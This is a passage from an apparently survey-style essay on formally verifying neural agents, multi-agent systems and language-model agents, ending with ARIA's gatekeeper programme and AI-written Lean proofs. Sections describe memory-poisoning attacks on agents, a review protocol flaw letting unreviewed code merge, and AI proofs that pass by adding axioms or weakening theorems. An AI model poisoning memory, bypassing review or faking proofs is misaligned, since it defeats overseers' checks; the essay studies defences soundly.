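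The pendulum's equations contain a sine, which is not piecewise linear. The researchers therefore trained further networks to approximate the sine and cosine, and verified the controller against this approximation. They suggest measuring the approximation's error, for example by averaging it over sample states. An average does not bound the error in any particular state, so the proofs apply to the approximated pendulum and not necessarily to the original one.

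*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019) is one of two extensions that made the model more realistic. It allows recurrent networks, which pass some numbers from one step to the next and so can remember earlier observations. For a given number of steps, it replaces the recurrent network with an equivalent feed-forward one, which a verifier can check as before.

*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) models environments in which several next states are possible, for example because of a gust of wind. It uses computation tree logic (CTL), which can express that something holds on all continuations or on at least one. For example, $\mathsf{AX}\,\mathsf{EX}\,p$ means that whatever happens in the next step, $p$ can hold in the step after that. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a state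 is reachable in such an environment, so the paper limits the formulas to a given number of steps.

### Two pilots and sixty-four cases

The first of these models with several agents came later in 2020, in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* by Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues. The model separates perception from decision. A network turns the state into a percept, such as a piece of advice, and ordinary rules list the actions the agent may then take. The separation is necessary for questions about strategy, because a network that outputs a single action leaves the agent nothing to choose.

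The logic is a bounded form of ATL\*. Its basic formula $\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle\,\mathsf{X}^k p$ means that agent $A$ can bring about $p$ after $k$ steps. The tool reduces such a formula to queries about networks, as a small example shows.

Two aircraft fly one above the other, and the gap $x$ between them is between 1 and 2 units. Both carry a network with a single unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - x)$, and a positive output is an alarm. Each pilot always has two options:

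| | Pilot A changes the gap by | Pilot B changes the gap by |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | +1 or +2 | 0 or +1 |
| No alarm | 0 or +1 | 0 or −1 |

The query is $\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle\,\mathsf{X}^2(x > 2)$: can pilot A make sure that the gap is above 2 after two steps?

The tool searches for a violation, which is a starting gap from which B can counter every choice A might make. B needs a reply to each of A's two options in the first step. These replies lead to two possible gaps, and A again has two options from each, so B needs four more replies. A complete plan for B therefore consists of six choices between two options, which gives $2^6 = 64$ plans.

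Each plan becomes one mixed-integer program. It covers the six states that can follow the start. Both aircraft run their network in each state, so the program contains 12 copies of the network. The program has a solution if some starting gap leaves all four final gaps at 2 or below.

None of the 64 programs has a solution. If A first adds 2, the gap is at least 3 and neither network raises an alarm. A then adds 1 and B can subtract at most 1, so the gap ends at 3 or more. Every plan has to include replies to these two moves by A, so every plan fails and the formula is true.

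If A could see B's move before choosing, the tool would need only 8 programs, because B would have to commit first, once at the start and once after each of A's two options. With the original order, a third step raises the number of programs from 64 to 16,384, and a fourth raises it to about a billion. Adding a third pilot with the same options as B would raise the number for two steps to 4,096. The tool can run the programs in parallel or combine them into one large program in which binary variables select the replies, but the solver still has to search the same possibilities.

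Akintunde and colleagues tested the tool, VENMAS, on two aircraft that each carry a prototype system for vertical collision avoidance. Each aircraft has nine networks of 315 ReLUs each, one for each possible previous piece of advice. A two-step program like the one above would contain at least 3,780 ReLUs. The tool checks whether one pilot can ensure a vertical separation of more than 100 feet after $k$ seconds, whatever the other pilot does. It also checks an easier version, in which the pilot can react to the other's move.

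The scenarios are milder than their description as "potentially dangerous encounters" suggests. The aircraft start 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation, and in three of the four starting positions they are already moving apart vertically at 10 feet per second. The formulas concern how soon the aircraft can separate, not whether they collide when they meet.

A more general weakness is that the strategies need not be uniform, so a pilot may act differently in two states that the pilot cannot tell apart. A proof that the pilot can reach safety may therefore rely on a strategy that no pilot could follow.

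### Teams with memory

Hosseini and colleagues combined several agents, memory and an unpredictable environment that each agent only partly sees. In their setting, the networks choose the actions, so the formulas describe what will happen rather than what an agent could achieve.

Memory gives errors another way to build up. Consider a recurrent unit whose two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ can take any values from 0 to 1 at each step:

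$$z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + z_{t-1}\big), \qquad z_0 = 0$$

The first inner unit can never exceed the second, so $z$ stays at 0. Interval arithmetic does not track this relation, so its upper bound on $z$ grows by 1 at every step. The tool therefore tries quick bounds first. If they are too loose, it builds an exact mixed-integer program, using the bounds to fix as many ReLUs as it can as active or inactive in advance.

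One experiment compared three generations of the method on a simulated moon lander controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units. The property to verify was that the lander's tilt stays below a given angle after a given number of steps. The ranges cover three values of this angle.

| Steps | 2019, recurrent network unrolled | 2023, exact program built step by step | 2025, with bounds added |
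|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 s | 6–7 s | 0.1 s or less |
| 3 | 414–440 s | 26–29 s | 0.2–15 s |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 10 | no answer in 10,000 s | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

Hosseini and colleagues claim a roughly tenfold speedup over the 2023 method for larger numbers of steps, but the speedup at ten steps is about fourfold. It is much larger for the first few steps, where quick bounds are sometimes enough.

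Their multi-agent test is a game in which two or four agents should spread out over an equal number of landmarks without colliding. Each agent has two recurrent layers of 8 units and five possible moves. One property is that within $t$ steps the first agent reaches a landmark and then stays at one for $t$ steps. The other is that during the first $t$ steps, this agent is never more than $t$ steps away from being at a landmark. Neither property covers collisions. The tests went up to $t = 9$, and the run time grew almost exponentially with $t$.

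The paper reports that only the "reach and stay" property holds for this game, which cannot be right because any run that satisfies it also satisfies the other property. The two labels have probably been swapped.

The proofs without a time limit all concern single agents. The tool took 5 to 12 seconds to prove that a network with two layers of 16 units each keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever. A network with all 32 units in one layer was much harder to check. One of its four queries took over two hours, and two ended without an answer. These proofs also approximate the cart's true equations with linear pieces. Over unlimited time, even a small error in the approximation could take the real cart outside the proved region, unless the proof leaves a margin for it.

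Control engineers have analyzed groups of neural controllers by computing reachable sets. *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) rewrites a group's equations so that its reachable states are easier to enclose, and applies the method to a platoon of vehicles and a power network. It claims to be the first work to address reachability explicitly for several agents with neural controllers. The claim is reasonable if it is limited to networks that act as controllers, because the networks in the 2020 aircraft model only give advice.

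All the agents in Hosseini and colleagues' experiments were trained with reinforcement learning, so the results are also an example of verifying multi-agent reinforcement learning, at least after training. They cite four other works on the subject, which they say treat the environment as random. A verifier can compute how likely a failure is in a random environment, but if the environment is merely unpredictable, it has to rule out every failure, however unlikely.

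### Games of chance

A second approach adds probabilities and lets each agent pursue its own goal. It grew out of PRISM-games, a model checker for games in which players move simultaneously and chance affects the outcome. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes an extension called neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic games.

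Each agent has a finite number of internal states and possible percepts, while the environment varies continuously. In every round:

1. All agents choose an action at the same time.
2. Chance determines each agent's new internal state, and fixed equations determine the new state of the environment.
3. Each agent's network classifies the new situation as one of its percepts.

A classifier with finitely many outputs divides the continuous states into regions, and all states in a region look the same to the agent. The algorithms therefore work with regions instead of single states.

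The algorithms cover two kinds of question. In a zero-sum game, where the other side tries to do as much harm as possible, they handle unlimited time, but only if later rewards count for less than earlier ones and all players see the full state. If the agents have separate goals, the algorithms look for an equilibrium over a limited number of rounds from one starting state, solving the last round first and working backwards.

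The equilibrium may be a Nash equilibrium or a correlated one, in which the players share a random signal. Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate the difference with three cars at an intersection, where the middle car's path crosses the paths of the other two. A car that gets through gains 5 points, and one that waits while others go loses 5. If a shared signal lets the middle car go half the time and the other two go the other half, every car averages 0. Without a signal, the fairest equilibrium gives each car about −9 to −10, because the cars mostly wait for each other.

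The main case study uses the same pair of aircraft as before, but gives each pilot a level of trust in the system, from 1 to 4, that affects which action the pilot chooses. This trust tends to rise when the pilot follows the advice and to fall when the pilot does not.

When both pilots play an equilibrium that maximises their vertical separation, they get more than 100 feet apart sooner than the zero-sum analysis suggests. As Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out, a zero-sum analysis would miss this. But the result is weaker, because a zero-sum strategy protects a pilot whatever the other one does, while the equilibrium depends on the other pilot also wanting to separate and playing the matching strategy.

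They also looked for strategies that balance safety against trust and fuel. With 3 seconds left before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the best strategy is for both pilots to follow all the advice, and both trust levels stay at 4. With 4 seconds left, the best strategy is for one pilot to ignore the advice once, and that pilot's trust then drops to 3 with probability 0.9. The horizons are short, and the results come from prototypes that reuse parts of PRISM-games.

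### Guess a strategy, then check it

Learned models can also help verify agents that contain no networks. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose strategies for finite multi-agent models and a model checker to check them. As with the learned ranking functions for hardware, a strategy is accepted only if it passes this check.

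They look for "natural" strategies, which are short lists of rules such as "if a train is in the tunnel, show red; otherwise show green". The total length of the conditions may not exceed a bound $k$. Existing tools go through all the lists, whose number can grow like

$$(p + b)^{k^2} \, a^k$$

for $p$ basic facts, $b$ logical connectives and $a$ actions. With four facts, three connectives, two actions and $k = 3$, this is already about 320 million.

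Instead, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, takes the model of the system and the formula as input and generates a strategy. If the checker rejects the strategy, the language model receives an explanation and may get one more attempt. A separate check determines whether the agents have any winning strategy, however complicated. If they have none, they cannot have a short one either, so the tool can safely stop.

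The outcome was right on 92% of 1,411 test problems. In 41 cases the checker rejected the proposed strategy, and in 72 the language model proposed none although a winning strategy existed. Some of those 72 may not be mistakes, because the existing strategy may have been too long for the bound. The 92% excludes another 51 problems where the output was cut off or unreadable. Counting these as failures lowers it to 89%.

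| Tool | States | Agents in the coalition | Bound $k$ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search (NatSTV) | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.8 s |
| Exhaustive search (NatSTV) | 12 | 3 | 10 | 313 s |
| Exhaustive search (NatSTV) | 14 | 3 | 10 | no answer in time |
| Language model and checker | 6 | 2 | 3 | 70 s |
| Language model and checker | 50 | 11 | 100 | 200 s |

The comparison gives the language model an advantage. An exhaustive search can prove that no short strategy exists, but a failed guess cannot, unless the separate check rules out every strategy. A larger $k$ also lengthens the exhaustive search but makes guessing easier, because more strategies are acceptable. When a strategy exists, though, the method can confirm it in models well beyond what the exhaustive tool can handle.

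### What agents without networks still have to themselves

| | Neural agents | Agents without networks |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in logic-based experiments | 2 to 4 | 60 diners or 120 muddy children; any number in some classes |
| Time, for several agents | bounds of up to 9 steps in the landmark game | unlimited |
| Strategies | a given number of steps; may rely on information the agent lacks | unlimited time; uniform if required |
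| Equilibria | a given number of rounds from one starting state | infinite runs, with temporal goals |
| Knowledge | no operator for it | full epistemic logic in MCMAS and MCK |

The Imperial College models and the neuro-symbolic games in the left column all fix the number of agents in advance, so a proof for four agents does not cover five. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's method could prove a property for any number of robots by checking a system of two.

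The gap is narrower for equilibria, which are hard to compute even without networks. The largest example in the PRISM-games study of a protocol for sharing a radio channel had four users. Gutierrez and colleagues note that checking for a Nash equilibrium takes doubly exponential time when the players have temporal goals, and becomes undecidable with more than two players who see only part of the state. Their tool EVE therefore assumes that every player sees the whole state.

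Some of the difference also comes from the systems being modelled. The muddy children and the diners have finitely many states, which a decision diagram can represent exactly. The aircraft and landmark experiments had to handle continuous quantities, such as an aircraft's altitude, as well as neural networks.

Knowledge is the most surprising omission, since a neural agent's perception largely determines what it can know. An agent knows something if it is true in every reachable state that looks the same to the agent. For a neural agent there may be infinitely many such states, and a verifier that works with bounds can only enclose them in a larger set. This set is enough to prove that a pilot knows the other aircraft is above, because if the aircraft is above in every state in the set that looks the same to the pilot, it is also above in the reachable ones.

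An enclosure of the system's reachable states is not enough to prove that an eavesdropper never learns a secret. The proof needs a state that the system can actually reach, in which the secret is different but everything looks the same to the eavesdropper. The state that the verifier finds may be in the enclosure but unreachable. An exact mixed-integer program would avoid this problem for a small number of steps, though it would have to compare two runs of the whole system at once.

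## Do these methods reach large language models and the agents built on them?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Nearly all such models are transformers, the same architecture as the small image classifiers that α,β-CROWN had so much trouble verifying in the 2026 competition. Researchers can work with larger transformers when the proof doesn't have to cover the whole model. Some recent proofs cover entire transformers that classify short texts, including TinyBERT, whose smaller version has about 14.5 million parameters. Others cover single components of GPT-2 small, a text generator from 2019 with about 124 million parameters, while some current models have around a trillion.

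### One attention head at a time

The part of a transformer that ordinary verifiers were not built for is attention. At each position in a text, an attention head takes a vector called the query and compares it with a vector called the key at every position it may read. The dot product of query and key is a score $s_j$. The head then outputs an average of further vectors, the values $v_j$, in which a higher score brings more weight:

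$$y = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A token's key and value both come from the same vector, and a verifier that bounds one operation at a time loses this connection. For example, an attention head might read one token with score 1 and value 0, and another with score $x$ and value $2 - x$, where $x$ is between 0 and 2. The second token's attention weight is highest at $x = 2$, where it is about 0.73, and its value is highest at $x = 0$, where it is 2. Multiplying these gives an upper bound of 1.46 on the output, but the true maximum is about 0.57 because no single $x$ gives both the highest weight and the highest value.

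*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) bounds attention weights and values jointly. Its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

Ataei also works out which part of the problem is hard. The exponentials are not to blame. If the query can vary along with the keys, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens, but if the query is fixed, a computer can find it quickly. It is also manageable when each word may only be replaced by one from a list. To test whether the output can reach some number $t$, rearrange the formula (with $v_j$ now a single number, the value in the direction of interest):

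$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(v_j - t) \ge 0$$

Once the query is fixed, each word contributes its own term, so one can choose the best replacement for each word separately. A sentence of 20 words with 10 options each has $10^{20}$ versions, but each test needs only about 1,900 terms. This works for a head that takes the words directly as input. In later layers, the vector at each position mixes information from several words, so one can no longer choose each replacement separately.

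When the vectors that an attention head reads change slightly, Ataei's bounds limit what that head can add to, for example, the gap between the scores of two possible next tokens. The heads together hold about 28 million of GPT-2's parameters. Separate bounds on each head do not establish that the model's prediction stays the same.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, do verify whole models, though much smaller ones. They tested ten transformers that judge whether a text is positive or negative, with 140 queries each. The difficulty is again the product of a query entry $q$ and a key entry $k$. If both lie between −1 and 1, two planes bound the product from above:

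$$a = q - k + 1, \qquad b = k - q + 1$$

The planes $a$ and $b$ both bound the product $qk$ from above. At $q = 1$ and $k = -1$, the product is −1, $a$ is 3 and $b$ is −1. At $q = -1$ and $k = 1$, the product is again −1, but $a$ is −1 and $b$ is 3. An existing verifier always uses the same plane. Taking the lower of the two at each point gives a better bound, but it isn't linear. Liu and colleagues therefore write it as $a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ and bound the ReLU with lines of adjustable slope, as verifiers already do. This gave more precise results on most queries but took longer. They still describe transformer verification as at a very early stage.

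Another option is to design the architecture so that a small change to the input cannot change the output much. If no score can change by more than $L$ times the length of a change to the image, and the highest score leads by $m$, then no change shorter than $m/(2L)$ alters the decision. *LipShiFT* (2025) uses such a limit to prove robustness for a vision transformer against changes of Euclidean length up to 36/255. A change of that length, spread evenly over a photograph with 3,072 values, shifts each value by about two thirds of one brightness step.

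### From vectors to text

Liu and colleagues' queries let the vectors of chosen words move by a small distance. Most points in such a region correspond to no word, and a synonym may lie outside it. The region also contains only sentences of one length, so it misses paraphrases that change the number of words. A proof of this kind can therefore cover some word substitutions, but not every paraphrase.

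Longer outputs bring back the closed-loop problem because a text generator, unlike a classifier that gives one answer, adds each token to its own input before choosing the next. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 tokens. If a small change in the prompt changes an early token, everything after it may differ, and a verifier has to follow both continuations.

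Most chatbots also pick their tokens partly at random. The usual formula, softmax, gives every token a positive probability, so the model can produce any text unless the developer cuts off the unlikely tokens. The claim "the model never reveals the password" is then false whatever the weights are. A verifier could at most prove that the probability of revealing it is small.

Finally, no formula defines a harmful reply, for much the same reason that none defines a pedestrian. A list of forbidden words is easy to check, but it blocks a nurse's question about overdoses and lets through dangerous instructions that avoid those words.

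### Proofs from an account of the weights

Understanding how a network works might make proofs about it shorter. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which computations a network's trained weights perform. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) uses such explanations to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy.

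The networks were transformers with a single layer of attention and nothing else, trained to name the largest of $K$ numbers. For lists of ten numbers from 1 to 64 there are about $10^{18}$ inputs, too many to run. Now suppose someone has found that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. If the weights always give a number a score at least 5 higher than any smaller number, then in every list of ten the largest number gets at least

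$$\frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-5}} \approx 94\%$$

of the attention. If the last number in the list supplies the query, checking the scores means comparing pairs of numbers for each possible last number, which is at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$ combinations. A second check has to confirm that the remaining 6% cannot change the answer.

The result is like a test-set score, but it covers every possible list. A poor explanation leads to a weak bound or a long proof, though even then the bound is true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge interpretability research, therefore treats the method as a way to grade explanations. It also lists later papers by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues that use the method.

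Size is the main obstacle. Any part of the weights that the explanation leaves out has to be treated in the proof as worst-case noise. Gross and colleagues found that these worst cases compound. They also could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying. They left networks with normalisation and ordinary hidden layers for future work, and GPT-2 has both in each of its 12 blocks.

### Rules around the model

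Developers can verify the software around a language model without verifying the model itself. An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a program, send an email or change a database. Ordinary code carries out these calls, so it can also refuse them.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces temporal rules on these calls. For example, a rule might require an agent to confirm a customer's identity before giving a refund. The correctness argument proceeds one call at a time. If the calls so far comply with the rules and the software permits only a compliant next call, the longer sequence also complies. A run may also end with an error. The argument does not depend on how the model chooses its calls, so it should hold for a model of any size.

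Agent-C's rules can refer to the outputs of earlier calls, but not to the output of the call being checked. It cannot enforce "never open a file that contains a password" in that form, because it does not know what is in a file before the file is opened. Like the shields for learned controllers, Agent-C is only as good as its rule. If the rule requires an agent to confirm a customer's identity before issuing a refund, an agent that does so and then refunds the wrong amount has complied. An agent that does nothing also complies, and refusing calls cannot make it do something useful.

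*PerMIT* (2026) deals with an agent's persistent memory, the notes it carries from one session to the next. An attacker who gets text into these notes could influence what the agent does weeks later. The paper states its theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. One theorem compares two runs that start from the same approved memory but face different attacks. If the transcripts meet a certain condition, both runs produce the same actions, replies and protected memory.

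The theorem holds for any strategy the agent follows, so it assumes nothing about the language model. It proves only that the attacker has not changed the agent's actions, not that those actions are good. The machine-checked part covers a single user and leaves out the protocol for sharing memory between users and all the claims about probability. Writing the theorems in Lean also exposed mistakes in the original specification.

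When several agents work together, the protocol between them can be flawed. Suppose one agent writes code, another reviews it and a third merges whatever has been approved. A model checker can represent each agent as free to take any step the protocol allows at any time. If the coding agent may still edit after approval, the checker finds the sequence submit, approve, edit, merge, in which unreviewed code is merged. A rule that every edit cancels the approval removes the flaw, whichever language models the agents use. The check doesn't cover whether the reviewer notices a bug, because the protocol has no variable for that.

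Tools like MCMAS can handle small protocols of this kind. But according to METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, about 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested exchanged messages in July 2026. For groups of that size, the most promising older methods reduce the problem of verifying any number of identical agents to verifying a few. These methods would require a protocol that fits their restrictions and agents that cannot communicate outside it.

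A model checker can also attach probabilities to the agents' choices. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), Yoshida and Parker plan to use PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to give quantitative guarantees for AI systems that handle business processes. The probabilities presumably come from observing the system, and they may no longer be right after an update to the model.

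### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would apply verification to everything a powerful AI system does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) asks for three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system and its environment affect each other;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

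Tegmark and Omohundro argued for provably safe systems in 2023. This approach has the same components as any verification problem, and the guarantee may be a probability, for example that the chance of a blackout in the next day is below one in a million. The intended scope is new, since the world model should include all future effects that matter to the specification.

Dickson (2024) and other critics object that the world cannot be modelled well enough for this. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most one in a million if the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. Then all anyone can conclude is

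$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; 0.000001 + 0.01.$$

A better proof reduces only the first term. Circuit engineers have decades of experience with their models and can make the second term small. For an AI system that advises a government or writes to millions of people, the model would have to predict how people react. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this research among its priorities but says that suitable models "remain challenging to construct".

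Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model need not be complete. The detail it needs depends on the specification and where the system will be used, and it can err on the side of caution by allowing more than could really happen. But if the model lets other drivers do anything, no braking car can be proved safe. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow several world models or a probability distribution over them, which helps unless the models all omit the same thing.

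The critics' other objection is that nobody can specify harm. One reply is to specify something narrower, and in *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026, Ammann suggests an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Someone still has to list the harmful outcomes, which is feasible for a power grid because operators already work within limits on voltage and frequency. No such list exists for a chatbot. Ammann wants the affected groups to deliberate about acceptable risks, but even if that settled who decides, someone would still have to work out how to write the decision as a formula.

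The Singapore document mentions that both objections can be avoided for some tasks by having the AI turn what it has learned into ordinary code and then verifying the code. It gives the example of a physicist, who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one to recognise their own mother. The objections therefore seem decisive, for now, against a guarantee for a general-purpose chatbot, but much weaker against a guarantee for a grid controller or a piece of software.

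### ARIA changes course

The largest test of the idea is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple initially directed the programme, which began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. ARIA wanted to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should only be deployed behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against a formal model before anyone acts on them.

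| Part of the programme | Original plan | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | £18 million for one organisation to develop the AI | cancelled, money moved to tools |
| Tools | languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | continues with a wider scope |
| Applications | power grids, clinical trials, telecommunications | follow-up funding dropped, new funding for cybersecurity |
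| Gatekeeper | international consensus | judged less likely, no longer the focus |

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have most of the abilities the £18 million was meant to pay for. He also thought he would probably have chosen none of the applicants anyway. In 2026 he became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

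The reason for dropping the physical applications is a more serious problem for the original idea. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI, useful for both good and harm, might not be made openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems that have to pass through it, so if anyone can use an equally capable system without one, the guarantee covers only the systems of people who choose to use a gatekeeper.

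The results ARIA has described so far are preparatory. The theory teams have to define the modelling languages in a document that ARIA expects to be as long as a dissertation. One application team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Neither is a guarantee about an AI system, though both may turn out to be useful.

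ARIA now wants teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to write the proofs, while a separate team tries to break the results. It is offering £20 million, including roughly £2.5 to £3.5 million for each of three to six teams, according to its *Funding opportunities* page. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page in mid-November 2026, the winners of an earlier cybersecurity call would be announced in the coming months.

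### Proofs written by AI

ARIA is betting that AI will make proofs cheap, and the evidence from 2026 supports this for conventional software. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that agents proved properties of cryptographic code, writing about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof. Claude Opus 4.6 completed most of the proofs. The paper estimates the cost at a few dollars per line of code, though this varies widely.

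In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it had used its system AlphaProof Code to produce proofs about libsignal, the encryption code of the Signal messaging app. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and language models together translated the security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then wrote the proofs, which Lean checked, and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to recheck. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and 5.3 million about the compiled program. The proofs therefore cover the machine instructions, unlike most proofs about neural networks.

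The work took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities. As a check, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, and the system proved the code insecure both times. This is good evidence that the specifications are not trivially true, though two bugs are a small sample.

Tom's Hardware compares the four weeks this work took with twenty years for the seL4 kernel and six for the CompCert compiler, but the comparison doesn't cover cost. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that Google would not disclose the cost, and that the researchers had a head start because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code. Signal Shot, a public project that Lean FRO (2026) runs with Signal and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation, also aims to verify the protocol and its code in Lean.

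The proofs also leave out a good deal. Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* notes that they cover conversations between two people but not group chats, and that the researchers assumed some cryptographic functions were secure without checking their code. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, people still have to trust about 26,000 lines that specify the security properties and describe how the processor works. That is much less to trust than the proof itself, which has 250 lines for each of these, but an error in them could produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

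An AI system can also prove the wrong statement by itself. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of tools for checking Lean proofs, explains that a file can compile without proving what its author intended. It may contain a weaker version of the theorem, or a new axiom that assumes the difficult part. The remedy is to write the theorem in a separate file and accept a proof only if the statement it proves matches that theorem. AXLE's check assumes that every statement entered Lean in the normal way, so it can miss a file built to violate that assumption. The paper refers to stricter tools.

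None of this helps if the separate file is wrong. Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, told Wired that the team does not want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs without human control, according to Infobae. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". AI can draft these too, as it did for Signal, but it does not have the authority to decide that a draft says what people want, and it cannot supply the measurements that show an assumption about the world is true.

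Mathematics is an easier case because people have already posed the statements to be proved. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that a related system solved 9 of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences.

Proofs have become easier to produce, but this has so far done little to help verify language models themselves. A model's weights don't have designed parts that a proof can be built around, as libsignal's code does, and Gross and colleagues needed a human explanation even for a single layer. An AI system might one day find explanations for larger models, and Lean could check proofs based on them. The system would still need a theorem to prove, and nobody has yet stated "the model's replies do no harm" as a theorem.
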